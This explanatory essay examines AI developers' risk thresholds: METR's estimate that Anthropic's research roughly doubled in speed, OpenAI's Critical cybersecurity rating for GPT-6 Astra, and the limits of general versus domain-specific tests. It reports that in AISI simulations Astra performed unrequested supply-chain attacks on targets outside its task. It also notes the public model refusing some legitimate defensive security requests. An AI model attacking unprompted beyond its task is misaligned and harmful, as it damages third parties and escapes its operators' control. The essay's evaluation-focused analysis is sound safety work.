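If AI made a company's research twice as fast, the company would reach Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's Critical level. The amount of progress this requires depends on the baseline rate. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year meant a 35 × 35 increase, or roughly a thousandfold.

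Anthropic has worked under a third version of its policy since February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Crossing a threshold no longer has the same consequences. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

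### GPT-6 Astra's security level

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and even during development for models at the Critical level. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

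Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench's recent vulnerabilities is consistent with a big advance. But the score alone couldn't justify a Critical classification, because the benchmark starts from known flaws and the Critical definition also requires finding unknown ones in well-protected systems.

AISI's tests were closer to real operations. The Next Web reported in September that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's security filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other organisations rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

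These percentages depend on both the model's ability to attack and its inclination to do so. In a run without an attack, the model may have been unable to carry one out, or it may not have tried. The 29.2% is therefore better evidence of how often Astra attacks unprompted under those conditions than of how often it would succeed if a criminal asked it to attack. The result does show that the model could put together a whole operation, which a test of individual exploits can't show.

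A Critical level in cybersecurity is little evidence about AI self-improvement, which OpenAI assesses separately. OpenAI's research data suggest that its models are much further from Critical in self-improvement. In October its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and researchers credited people with the central ideas for Astra's pretraining. Neither result indicates a superhuman research agent or a fivefold increase in speed, either of which would count as Critical.

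The High level for self-improvement is a closer match. In the survey, nearly all of OpenAI's researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, which is almost exactly the comparison in the threshold. However, the survey covered a newer model than the original Astra, and it measured preference rather than output.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold concerns the company's rate of progress, which outsiders can't observe directly because the newest models are unreleased. The company therefore invited METR to study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

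METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evidence included training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share, according to a METR passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

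METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. This comparison measures what the company's research produces but doesn't directly measure how well any model does research.

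| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, across alternative methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Estimate published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

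The Haiku estimate is lower because METR had data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these models, which finished training between July and October. The result depends on a small number of scores, so a single new model can change a slope estimated over one year.

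A ratio of growth rates doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary unit, but Lewis's objection that a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale still applies. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year at first and later by 19 points a year. If each point in the higher range represents a quarter less real progress, progress became about 1.4 times as fast, not 1.9 times.

#### Objections to the estimate

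Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. After allowing for this jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4 times. In the example above, five of the 19 points would come from the jump and 14 from the underlying trend.

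Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. But he argues that the newer internal models rule this out, because progress stayed fast after Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Few outsiders can check this claim, though it may be true.

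The lower figure for all developers also has more than one explanation. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, perhaps because the company tuned them less closely to benchmarks than its competitors tuned theirs. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up on tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check for this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result. According to Rodriguez, he ended up convinced by it.

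Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Models may not have improved as quickly at messier work. But the index could also miss real progress. METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

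#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and rarely contributed on its own.

In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. If coding and experiments each take half of a project's time, making the coding 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

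METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times during the study. It couldn't publish much of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that also controlled what METR could publish. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its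 findings depended on them.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's earlier judgements had rested on weaker evidence. By February 2026 its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it assessed the risk from automated research mainly by surveying 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but thought the evidence didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, the sample was small, and people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it completely.

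In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

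Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was literally correct, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its own threshold. The uncertainty is so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

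The October estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold either, because its interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides. The answer also depends on whether the rule counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. If total progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to 1.8. Anthropic would then be at the threshold if all acceleration counts, and slightly below it if only AI's part does. Even the second calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

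Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company was still evaluating the implications. Its plans for crossing the threshold include much stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

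### What each approach can miss

The two invented models show how a careful company can still overlook a danger. A rule that requires safeguards when a model's average score reaches 50% would cover the all-rounder but not the specialist, which is more useful to the criminal. A rule that requires them when any single skill score reaches 80% would cover the specialist but not the all-rounder, which is more dangerous when acting alone.

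A model's score on a general index may hardly change if the model improves greatly at exploiting software but at nothing else. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration also applies to well-specified tasks as a group, so it doesn't show which dangerous skill is improving fastest.

Separate thresholds have the second problem, and repeated attempts make it worse. The all-rounder completes 22% of attacks without help. If it attacked ten businesses and the results were independent, it would succeed at least once 91% of the time. Real failures often have a common cause, and defenders may notice the first attempt, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, a developer could not dismiss the risk just because every skill was below 80%.

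Dangerous skills can also fall outside the listed categories. Tricking an employee is a form of persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its main categories in 2025. Google DeepMind, however, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model could combine moderate skill in a listed category with moderate skill in an unlisted one, and neither result would prompt stronger safeguards.

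Testing the complete operation is the most direct way to detect a dangerous combination of skills. AISI's simulated networks can reveal such a combination without a separate pass mark for each skill, but each simulation covers only one way of causing harm. A model's failure on one network is weak evidence that it couldn't attack a different one, and a biological attack would need entirely different tests.

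A general measure can help decide when to run these expensive tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, made a fourfold increase in effective compute one of the triggers for a full assessment of specific dangers. The general measure only had to show whether a model had changed enough for the old results to be unreliable.

Using both general and domain measures takes more staff time and produces more false alarms. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, plus the time of Anthropic's own staff, and it addressed one risk at one company. If a company runs ten independent tests and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a dangerous ability, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The resulting safeguards can restrict legitimate work. For instance, the public version of Astra refuses advanced security requests, some of which may come from people trying to protect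 their own systems.

A company could save money by calculating a general index for every new model and running full simulations only when the index rises sharply. This could miss a model that is strong in only one domain, so the company would still need at least a short test of each skill that could cause serious harm on its own.
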